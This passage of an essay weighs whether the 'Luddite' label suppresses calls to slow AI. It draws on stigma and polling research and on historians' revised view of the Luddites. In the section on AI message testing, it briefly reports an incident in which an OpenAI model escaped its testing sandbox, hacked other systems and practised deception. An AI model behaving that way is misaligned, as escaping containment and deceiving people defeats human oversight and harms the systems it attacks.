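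A 2013 study of activists by the psychologist Nadia Bashir and four colleagues comes closer to the Luddite label, because it varied the person giving the advice. In one comparison, quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*, participants were less motivated to behave in environmentally friendly ways when the advice came from a "typical" environmentalist than when it came from an "atypical" one or from someone the researchers had not described. Negative stereotypes of environmentalists and feminists also made people less willing to associate with them, according to Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, which summarises the study's five parts. The University of Toronto reports that the stereotypes included being militant and eccentric, and that the sample for the environmental work was 140 Americans.

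So a good proposal can lose support because of who seems to be making it, as Winner feared. But 140 people is a small sample, and a description of a typical activist conveys much more than a one-word label does. Bashir's participants were also deciding whether to change their own habits, and someone who dislikes environmentalists may refuse to recycle but still vote for a pollution law.

Accusations about motives may do more damage than the label "Luddite". PsyPost (2018) reported on two studies, the second a repeat of the first, which suggested that attacking scientists' motives was just as effective as attacking their science. Barnes, the researcher, warned that a single publication does not settle the question. If the finding holds, it applies better to accusations of "regulatory capture" than to "Luddite", which implies that someone is mistaken rather than corrupt. Amodei's critics may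 therefore do him more damage than Joy's did, though nobody has compared the two accusations directly.

### Expecting disagreement

A label could also work without changing anyone's mind, if people avoid saying things that might attract it. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a similar theory in the 1970s, the spiral of silence. In her theory, people who think most others disagree with them say less. Their opinion then seems rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it keep quiet. One reader on the AI forum had suspected something similar about the apparent consensus against slowing AI.

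Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" revisited*, pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. They found a weak correlation, 0.10, between how much support people perceived for their opinion and how readily they expressed it. If half of a group expected agreement, the other half expected disagreement, and half of the whole group spoke up, that correlation would mean that 55% of those expecting agreement spoke, compared with 45% of those expecting disagreement. The relationship was no weaker online.

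The correlation rose to 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which they experience directly. In the same imaginary group, 67 of every 100 people who expected agreement would speak, compared with 33 of every 100 who expected disagreement. This was the largest effect among the situations Matthes and colleagues compared, so luck may have inflated it. The correlation also can't show whether expecting agreement leads people to speak, since outspoken people may assume that others agree with them.

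The larger figure is more relevant to AI safety researchers with friends at AI companies, who may have worried more about awkwardness with those friends than about a stranger's insult in a newspaper. But the pooled studies measured expected disagreement about politics, not fear of a particular insult. Presumably few participants were risking a grant or a job, and the effect could be even larger for researchers who are.

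Experts may also understate a danger when no one is threatening them with a label. Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to predict less change than later occurred, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". They traced it to the value scientists place on restraint and on not sounding emotional. They compared past predictions with later measurements, which can show that the predictions were too low but not why. If they are right about the cause, an AI researcher's mild public statement may reflect ordinary professional restraint. Nobody can yet compare warnings of human extinction with the outcome, so it is much harder to tell whether AI researchers have understated or overstated the danger.

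### Extreme demands beside moderate ones

Leahy and Gabe's colleagues worried that demanding a halt would hurt the chances of their smaller requests. Sociologists study this problem as the effect of a "radical flank", the part of a movement with more extreme aims or methods than the rest. A radical flank could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

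Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The experimenters varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment (1,656 participants), the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

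The stone-throwing raised support for the moderate group from 69 to 73 out of 100, a small effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. The extreme demand made almost no difference. When the first group was peaceful, support for the moderates was 68 if that group made the milder demand and 70 if it made the extreme one, a difference that could be due to chance. The other experiment, on animal rights, also found no clear effect of extreme aims on support for the moderates.

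Extreme aims did reduce support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7 when it wanted to end all human use of animals instead of improving conditions on farms. Applied to AI, this suggests that campaigners who demand a complete halt will lose support without taking much from colleagues who ask for safety tests. The experiment also provides little evidence that an extreme demand alone will make a moderate one look attractive.

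Two features of the experiments may have protected the moderates. Participants read about one group straight after the other, which sharpens the contrast between them, and no opponent was trying to blur that contrast. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the two factions are one. The Luddite label blurs factions in this way, as when ITIF nominated AI "alarmists" alongside campaigners against autonomous weapons.

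Later experiments have had less consistent results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used fake newspaper articles about a British university's catering (485 participants) and about American protests against fracking (455 participants). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the catering experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the fracking experiment. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Most campaigning for an AI pause has consisted of letters, articles and peaceful demonstrations, so the results about extreme aims are more relevant to it than the results about stone-throwing.

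### Testing messages about AI

Groups that want AI regulated have tested which arguments people find compelling. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. For each question, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked the theme fourth.

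The method only ranks messages against one another, so people may still find the lowest-ranked one persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues also wanted to mobilise the public and were arguing for a strategy based on everyday harms. They attributed the result to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the remoteness of the danger. The test measured none of these, nor whether participants feared looking foolish. A message about extinction can fail because people find it far-fetched, even if it carries no stigma.

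Tests in 2026 support that reading. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei in the July script persuaded liberals much more than conservatives, though nobody could easily call these men ignorant of AI.

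By the August sessions, details had emerged of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", a closed testing environment, and had hacked others and practised deception. Engagious replaced the famous names with this story, and participants stopped regarding the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. The July script had apparently lacked an example rather than a more respectable speaker. But the firm had also changed other parts of the script, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it doesn't report the number of participants, so the size of the effect is unknown.

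The participants also supported all six policies in the script, including outside tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men objected that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. They used the arms-race argument to support a joint limit, as Grace's game would suggest. The opposing script, with its promises of great gains in health, food and wealth, did poorly with both liberals and conservatives.

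### What the public already thinks

Most adults in the United States think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said so and 8 percent said it was moving too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was moving too fast. The research centre AP-NORC drew its respondents from a panel recruited by random sampling. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives nearly the same figure, 63 percent, for February.

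The wording of a question can change such results considerably. To see how much, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37 percent did in a Pew survey. But all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

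People can feel uneasy about AI without wanting to halt it. Two polls included more direct questions about restraint. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in June 2026.

| Proposal | Choice offered | For | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
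| Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger | Support or oppose | 67% | 16% | Verasight |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | The ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| The same ban | The ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
| Build no AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |

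Support for the ban drops from 63 to 21 percent when voters can choose safety standards instead. Stigma can't explain the drop, because the ban was the same in both questions. Most voters apparently want somebody to control the danger and prefer the less drastic way of doing it. Campaigners who ask for standards may therefore be choosing the more popular policy rather than trying to avoid being called Luddites.

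The last row is harder to interpret. It describes a halt with a condition much like the ban's but avoids the word "ban," and 82 percent supported it. Part of the difference probably comes from the format, since people readily agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they don't have to give anything up. The halt also covers fewer systems than the ban. A fair test of the word would describe the same policy to everyone but call it a "ban" for only half. The AI Policy Institute recruited its voters from opt-in online panels, which are less reliable than random samples.

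A permanent halt has much less support. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. Someone who called for relinquishment, as Joy did, would still be in a minority.

### Whether the stigma is stronger among experts

If most of the public wants AI to slow down, fear of the Luddite label may mainly affect people who work in technology and policy. The known examples are consistent with this. ITIF and David Friedberg, whom NPR quoted, both work in those fields, and most of the people who described fearing the label worked on AI. But these are also the people whom journalists interview and whose essays survive, so the examples would look much the same even if the stigma were spread evenly across the public.

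A survey could settle this by asking AI researchers what they think about slowing AI, what they would say in public and what they believe their colleagues think. No such survey seems to exist. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows that the method is practical. It asked both researchers and the public about a hypothetical AI project, and varied whether the project had safeguards. An experimenter could just as easily vary whether a critic had called a proposal Luddite.

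The closest evidence on whether AI researchers hide support for a pause comes from a survey by Grace and her colleagues in late 2023. They asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About a third chose a slower rate than the current one, and slightly more chose a faster one. Wanting slower progress is weaker than supporting a pause, and the survey did not ask whether anyone was hiding an opinion. Still, it suggests that researchers who wanted AI slowed were a large minority in their field when they would have been a majority almost anywhere else in the country. If the spiral of silence applies, they would speak more freely to strangers than to colleagues.

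## What historians now say about the Luddites

People who use or fear the Luddite label usually picture workers who hated machines, misunderstood them and lost. Many historians once did too. Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, complained that an excellent book of 1950 could still describe Luddism as a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie" (a Jacquerie is a peasant revolt). He blamed an assumption inherited from nineteenth-century middle-class writers that somebody had to teach workers economic truth. The prosecutor at York had made the same assumption in 1813.

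Few historians would now defend the old picture of the Luddites, but they disagree about what should replace it. One difficulty is that the name covers three trades in three regions, and a claim about one may not hold for another.

### What the Luddites wanted

In Nottinghamshire the framework knitters mainly wanted better pay and an end to shoddy goods. They worked on the stocking frame, a machine invented about two hundred years earlier. According to Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they broke nothing in their first protests, early in 1811. In the village of Arnold they took the jack-wires out of the frames and left them in churches as hostages. They wanted the hosiers, the merchants who ran the trade, to pay fair prices in cash instead of goods and to hire only men who had served an apprenticeship. They also wanted an end to "cut-ups", cheap stockings made from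 pieces cut out of a wider cloth. On 11 March magistrates dispersed a crowd of knitters who had come to Nottingham market place to complain. That night some of them broke about 60 frames at Arnold.

The Yorkshire croppers did object to machines. Gig mills and shearing frames did the finishing work that had made croppers' skill valuable, so no wage agreement could have removed the threat. The old ban on gig mills gave the croppers a legal argument until Parliament repealed the ban in 1809.

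Lancashire is the hardest region to interpret because weavers there faced steam-powered looms but were also hungry and had political grievances. One of their petitions to Parliament supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures but achieved nothing. A strike won them a 20 percent rise, which they lost in the slump of late 1810, just as food became scarce and expensive. On 13 April 1812 Stockport spinners joined colliers and carters in a food riot at Macclesfield. The next day the same group attacked a steam-powered factory at Edgley and broke its looms.

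Horn (2005) reports in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* that at Middleton the defenders of another factory killed five attackers, and a crowd of colliers came back to complete the attack. Looms did not threaten the colliers' own jobs. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, found it difficult to distinguish the motives of the unions, weavers' committees and radicals active around Manchester.

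E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), traced these grievances to a common political cause. Old statutes had regulated apprenticeship and allowed magistrates to fix wages. Workers petitioned Parliament to enforce such laws, but Parliament repealed them. It had also restricted unions through the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800. Thompson called Luddism a "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", when the country's rulers imposed free-market economics against the will of working people. In his account, men broke machines after lawful methods had failed.

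The sequence fits the croppers well, since Parliament removed their protection less than three years before they attacked, but it fits the knitters less well. The 1809 repeal concerned the woollen trades, and Griffin dates the failure of the knitters' own bill on wages and apprentices to the 1770s. They responded by destroying some 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had testified against them. By 1811 their grievance was more than thirty years old. Bad trade and expensive food better explain the timing of the attacks, and Griffin credits the historian Adrian Randall with the point that the loss of legal protection did not make Luddism inevitable.

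Thompson believed that the Luddites had revolutionary potential, according to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*. Most later historians disagree. Horn describes a consensus that Britain was too well governed, and its people too firmly repressed, for a revolution.

Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural ‘Task-scapes’ in 1812*, goes further and rejects the idea that Luddism was a stage in the making of a working class. She keeps Thompson's emphasis on custom, but thinks historians have to explain each outbreak in terms of its own locality. Her evidence includes the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield. In April 1812 he heard that the Luddites would attack threshing machines next, and he stood guard over his grain stacks until nearly one in the morning. Many of his neighbours dismantled their machines, which he thought would only encourage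 an attack. On 10 May somebody burned a barn containing a thresher about six miles away. Nobody identified the culprit, and Navickas calls the case for rural Luddism impressionistic.

### Which machines they broke

Hobsbawm distinguished two kinds of machine breaking. In the first, which he called "collective bargaining by riot", workers damaged an employer's property to win a dispute and had no special hostility to the machines. In the 1740s Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery and won a sizeable wage rise. In 1765 they smashed machines and won the right to choose a new employer when their annual contract ended. They had no quarrel with the machinery, which made their work possible.

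Machine breaking suited workers who could not easily strike. The knitters were scattered across many villages and had no strike fund, so an employer could find others to do the work, but nobody could work a broken frame. Hobsbawm quotes an 1814 letter from Nottingham's town clerk, written during a strike against one firm, J. and George Ray. That firm's workers mostly owned their frames and could simply stop supplying it. Most other firms rented frames out and so controlled the men who used them. The clerk thought that destroying those firms' frames, the old method, was probably the most effective way to coerce them.

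In the second kind, workers attacked a machine because it threatened their jobs. Hobsbawm accepted that they had good reason to, and cited Ricardo, but he made three qualifications:

- Workers were selective. Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones that suited only factories. Printers caused little trouble over power presses, but fought later typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade them.
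- Resistance was surprisingly weak. Employers tended to bring in machines when trade was good and displaced workers could find other jobs. By the next slump, new workers were already running the machines.
- Many people who were not workers sympathised. Merchants and manufacturers in Rossendale, in Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms some years before anyone smashed them. In 1830 some Wiltshire farmers left their threshing machines out in the open for rioters to destroy.

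Hobsbawm classed the Nottinghamshire attacks entirely as bargaining, writing that they were not aimed at new machinery "at all". Griffin's account suggests this is too simple. By the autumn of 1811 hosiers were using more of the newer wide frames, on which they could employ women for less than they paid men. On 10 November attackers at Bulwell destroyed all of one hosier's wide frames and left his standard frames alone. If they had only wanted to cost him money, they could have broken any of his frames. But later that year knitters also broke standard frames whose owners paid reduced rates or employed women. They objected to how employers used frames, and wide frames were the type employers could most easily use against them.

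Randall compared how Yorkshire and the West Country received the scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning. Yorkshire clothiers accepted it after some early opposition, because scribbling was one of several jobs that men did in their small workshops. In the West Country, scribbling was a separate trade whose workers depended on it entirely, and they fought the engine for much longer. Randall's evidence from Wiltshire also counts against Hobsbawm's remark that machine breaking belonged to trades where unions hardly existed. In 1802, Wiltshire cloth workers had an early union, the Brief Institution, and went on strike while others burned mills.

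According to Horn, the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari argues that the machine breakers were trying to influence which of several technical solutions would prevail, and that their thinking resembled the modern idea of "appropriate technology", meaning tools that suit the community that uses them. The jennies of 1778–80 are good evidence for this. Such thinking is harder to find in Binfield's collection of threatening letters, which mostly appeal to religion, community and custom, much as threatening letters had for the previous fifty years.

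Another criticism is that historians who sympathised with the Luddites explained away their dislike of machines. *Reinterpreting ‘Luddism’*, a chapter in Martin Bauer's 1995 collection on resistance to new technology, complains that political and social historians treated Luddism as a symptom of depression or high food prices instead of direct hostility to technological change. It adds that even Hobsbawm considered industrial violence out of date by the early nineteenth century. The complaint is fair about the Yorkshire croppers. The claim that the Luddites had nothing against machines is roughly true of Nottinghamshire, though somewhat exaggerated, but it leaves out Yorkshire.

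### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The best statistical evidence on whether machines caused unrest comes from the Swing Riots, nearly twenty years after the Luddites. The rioters were farm labourers and village craftsmen. Threshing grain by hand to separate it from its husk had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive.

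In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared the presence of threshing machines with unrest across 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. To locate the machines, they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements that either offered a farm with one or listed a maker's customers. They added the machines recorded in official surveys of agriculture. For unrest, they used an existing list of more than 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832, including arson and attacks on officials as well as on machines. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with at least one recorded thresher, compared with 13.6 percent of those with none.

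This comparison can't show that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying threshers where they expected trouble, which would hide some of the effect, or something else may have encouraged both threshers and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought threshers but would not itself lead to riots, and chose soil type. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many threshers as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type made no clear difference to unrest before 1830, but parishes with heavy soil had far fewer riots from 1830 to 1832.

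Caprettini and Voth estimated that each additional thresher led to about 6.5 more riots, using only the differences in machinery that soil could explain. The figure is hard to take literally, since only 3.5 percent of parishes had three or more riots. But their records missed most of the machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked threshers, only 36 had ever advertised one, so each recorded machine probably stands for several others. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through threshers. Wheat-growing parishes might have been more restless for some other reason, although Caprettini and Voth found no difference in population density, poor relief or the share of people working on the land.

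The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. It shows that a labour-saving machine could cause unrest, which is evidence against treating machines as incidental to machine breaking in general. But many other things mattered too. By the same figures, about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no thresher on record, though many must have had one. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep.

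Griffin emphasises other aspects of the same riots. He points out that farmers in West Sussex had used threshing machines for nearly 40 years before anyone there broke one in 1830, and that gangs who destroyed machines usually also demanded higher wages and poor relief. These facts are compatible with Caprettini and Voth's result, because a labourer could put up with a threshing machine while he had other winter work and attack it once he had none.

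### What machine breaking achieved

Hobsbawm judged bargaining by riot "at least as effective" as any other pressure weavers, seamen or miners could apply before national unions existed. He admitted this was a modest claim. Success usually meant keeping wages where they were. He also thought machine breaking "patently" could not stop industrial capitalism, but had delayed certain machines in some places.

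Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, is much less sympathetic to the people who resisted, yet he agrees that they sometimes succeeded. The main cases are these:

| Place and date of attacks | Machine | What followed | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and Bolton, 1768–69 | Small spinning jennies | Grudging acceptance as cotton created new jobs | Griffin |
| Somerset, 1776 and 1781 | Spinning jennies | Not in wide use until the late 1780s | Griffin |
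| Leicester, 1787 | Spinning machinery | Apparently discouraged for a generation | Horn |
| Wiltshire, around 1802 | Gig mills | Did not return until after 1815 | Horn |
| Nottinghamshire, 1811–12 | Stocking frames | Higher wages and fewer cut-ups, briefly | Horn |
| Yorkshire, 1812 | Shearing frames | Out of use, briefly | Horn |
| Lancashire, 1820s | Power looms | No delay | Mokyr |
| Southern England, 1830 | Threshing machines | Not in general use again in many districts until the 1840s | Griffin |

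The Luddites did poorly by this measure. In the first wave of attacks they destroyed about 1,000 of the 25,000 stocking frames, or 4 percent. By early April 1812 the croppers and frightened owners had put most of Yorkshire's shearing frames out of action, except in the largest mills, but this success did not last. The longest delays came from people whom nobody called Luddites at the time. Hobsbawm thought the quick defeat of 1812 had misled later writers into believing that machine breaking never worked.

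Some of the delays may have had other causes. Petitioners said in 1816 that Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war but was now getting more every day, and the end of the war had changed the whole cloth market. Employers also had doubts about expensive new machines, and Hobsbawm admitted that nobody could separate the effect of these doubts from that of the riots. Historians also disagree about the power loom. Nuvolari thinks the burning of a Manchester factory in 1792 was the main reason weavers' employers adopted it so late, whereas Mokyr was writing about riots a generation later, when the machine was harder to stop. *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an early version of Caprettini and Voth's work, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades where the Swing rioters had been active, but their 2020 article does not repeat this.

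Horn compared England with France to find out why resistance so often failed in England. Between 1785 and the spring of 1789, metalworkers, ribbon makers and miners around Saint-Étienne intervened at least seven times against new machines and the foreign workers who had brought new methods. The town government took the workers' side when they drove out two Belgians who had introduced a faster way to forge musket barrels. After the Revolution began, French manufacturers had to fear that a riot over machines might grow into a much larger uprising.

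English manufacturers could count on the army. After rioters destroyed James Hargreaves's spinning jennies in the late 1760s, he moved to Nottinghamshire, a county already known for frame-breaking, and started again. Horn thinks a manufacturer on the Continent would have found this incomprehensible. His explanation is tentative, but Mokyr independently reached much the same view, that Britain's advantage lay in a government that consistently sided with innovators. If they are right, the Luddites lost both because the machines were superior and because the state sent troops against them.

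Mokyr disagrees with the Luddites' defenders about whether a Luddite success would have been good. He argues that when an organised group of people who were likely to lose from an invention blocked it, doing so "served the narrow interests of a small and selfish group" at everyone else's expense. In his account, the West Country, where resistance was best organised, lost its industry. The timing fits, but Horn describes the region as already losing ground to Yorkshire, and people in a declining trade may also resist machines more strongly.

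The knitters' demands give Mokyr's argument some support. The knitters wanted to keep out workers who had not served an apprenticeship, and some broke frames because women were using them. A woman who needed the wage, or a family that could afford only cut-ups, had reason to hope that the knitters would lose. Accounts that present the Luddites only as defenders of fair work often leave these people out. Thompson, who did more than anyone to restore the Luddites' reputation, allowed that their hostility to industrialism may have been backward-looking. He did so in the same preface where he promised to rescue "the Luddite cropper" from posterity's condescension. He asked readers to judge these men's hopes by what the men had experienced, not by how things turned out.

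### Wages in the machine breakers' lifetimes

Whether workers shared in the gains from machinery is a separate dispute, mostly among economists. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that in the first half of the nineteenth century wages stagnated while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described such conditions in the 1840s. According to his figures, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by 12 percent. Wages kept up with output after the middle of the century, when a knitter who was 30 at the start of the frame-breaking would have been nearly 70.

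Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the idea that employers took a growing share. He agrees that what workers could buy grew more slowly than output, but finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true because workers mostly bought things other than what they made. Suppose a weaver produces 10 percent more cloth and still receives half of its value, while bread becomes 10 percent dearer relative to cloth. His share is the same, but he can buy no more bread than before.

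Crafts also found a smaller gap between output and wage growth. ITIF (2020), which cites his work to rebut doubts that new technology will help ordinary workers, reports that output per worker rose 16 percent and wages 12 percent between 1770 and 1820. Much of the difference from Allen's figures comes from the choice of years, since output grew faster after 1820. In both sets of figures, the average worker gained very little for half a century.

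That does not prove that machines held wages down. Britain's population was growing fast, which increased both the number of people looking for work and the demand for food. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) describes the slow rise in wages as possibly a good outcome in the circumstances. Without the machines, wages might have fallen.

National averages can also hide the ruin of a single trade, such as the croppers'. Mokyr is impatient with resistance, but he accepts that the new jobs "were never the same as the old ones", and that workers could lose their standing, independence and communities along with their trade.

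## Whether the revised history changes the lesson

People who bring up the Luddites against a proposal for restraint may mean that people who resist a technology are irrational, that resistance is futile, or that resisters are wrong about where the technology leads. Each claim needs its own test, because one worker could understand a machine perfectly and still be unable to stop it, while another could stop it but be wrong about what it would have done. The historians' findings weaken some of these claims more than others.

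### Whether resisters are irrational

The revised history overturns this claim, at least as it applies to the Luddites. The men who broke a hosier's wide frames at Bulwell but left his standard frames alone knew which machines threatened their pay. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, an essay on why some scientists are "feeling a bit Luddite", the astrophysicist Williams (2026) argues that the Luddites correctly understood the threat to their way of life.

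Lancashire's weavers may have recognized the threat from power looms before the machines had done them much harm. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, against 212,000 handloom weavers, and the early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. Weavers' pay had been falling for years, but there were too few machines to be the main reason. The trade was easy to learn and had become crowded. By the mid-1820s, a power loom had up to a 7.5-fold advantage over a handloom. If the rioters of 1812 feared the power loom, and were not only hungry and angry with factory owners, their fear was justified.

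Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, give a less flattering account. They compare the Luddite and Swing riots to the Occupy Wall Street protests, as movements with many causes and "a somewhat unclear set of goals". They think historians have greatly exaggerated workers' fear of being replaced by machines, except in the case of the Yorkshire croppers. Even on this account, the rioters had real grievances about pay and working practices.

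Anyone who calls today's critics irrational therefore needs evidence from what those critics believe. Sometimes that evidence exists. The people who thought they saw submarines in Lake Michigan firing rays at the shore were not reasoning well about atomic energy, and the revised history of the Luddites does not make that reasoning sound.

### Whether resistance is futile

Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes an argument its author has met in several fields, that AI will shape the future whether people like it or not. On this view, anyone standing in its way is "as hopeless as the manual weavers" who resisted mechanical looms. The author, who works at an applied ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston, thinks the argument is misleading.

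The history weakens the claim but does not refute it. Some machine breakers delayed a machine for a decade or more, and even Mokyr and colleagues count the Swing riots among the few cases in which political action slowed mechanisation. The Luddites themselves won little that lasted, though they lost to troops as well as to better machines. Without the troops, competition from places that kept the machines might still have defeated them, but more slowly.

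Textile machinery is also a narrow sample. In a comment on his research, Maas, who studies the governance of AI, described a survey of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, declined or abandoned a technology. He said that many still needed much more analysis. His essay for Verfassungsblog gives examples:

- States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had considered or begun.
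- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon.
- The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it.
- For centuries the English neglected mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas warns that people easily overlook such cases, because they remember terrible new weapons and the treaties that failed to prevent them but seldom read about weapons that were never built. Those who do tend to assume that such a weapon would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it could.

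That assumption is sometimes correct. Maas accepts that some developers stopped because they thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and a few of his examples look weak for this reason. Both cost and danger ended the nuclear-powered aircraft. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. The flying shuttle isn't a case of restraint, because although weavers could have used it thousands of years before 1733, nobody had thought of it.

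A list of successes also can't show how often restraint succeeds, since nobody has made a list of failures to compare it with. The nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence because Maas gives a total. But when one country gives up its bomb, other countries can still keep theirs. If one AI system could cause a catastrophe, persuading most developers to stop would not be enough.

AI Impacts, the group where Katja Grace works, uses a stricter definition that answers the objection about cost. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could expect substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated, which are geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials (in which researchers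 infect volunteers on purpose). It also lists about a dozen more that seem plausible but that the group has not yet examined.

By the group's rough estimates, countries that turned against nuclear power lose $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The estimated loss from forgoing challenge trials during the Covid-19 pandemic is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. If these figures are anywhere near right, people can refuse a very tempting technology and be badly wrong to do so.

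Maas does not think restraint on AI would be easy. In the cases he studied, restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. In 2022 he thought AI mostly lacked these features. The public has since become much warier, but AI companies also have far more to sell.

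### Whether resisters are wrong about where a technology leads

David Friedberg made this third claim when he dismissed fears about AI and jobs as Luddite. The revised history is consistent with much of it. Mokyr and colleagues conclude that the Luddites' fears that machinery would impoverish workers "were not realized" in the end. The machines could replace only a limited number of human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Later inventions created new industries, so a handloom weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator.

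Weavers who predicted ruin for their trade were right, though. Acemoglu and Johnson report that a handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while factory workers' pay barely changed. A parliamentary committee found that weavers' weekly earnings would buy an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds around 1820. Mokyr and colleagues call the transition "by and large a one-generation affair", which is short for an economy but would cover most of a weaver's working life.

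The Luddites were wrong only if they were predicting what would happen to workers in general over several generations. It is hard to tell from their letters how many of them were.

Their opponents also made a forecasting mistake. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Workers rioted against the spinning machines in 1779 but then stopped, because plentiful, cheap yarn increased demand for weavers and many former spinners took up the loom. In the good years before 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought this experience led many economists to expect every new machine to be as painless. When the power loom came, no related trade was growing fast enough to employ the weavers.

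Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably helped change the mind of one such economist, David Ricardo, because he entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee that heard evidence about poverty. They admit that nobody has pinpointed when he changed his mind.

An economist in 1800 who dismissed fears about machines because a recent alarm had proved false would have been wrong about the next one. The same caution applies to AI. Mokyr and colleagues argue that the Luddites' fears did not come true mainly because nineteenth-century machines could do only some kinds of work. A system that could do nearly every job, including newly created ones, would not have that limit.

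### Whether workers' power decided the outcome

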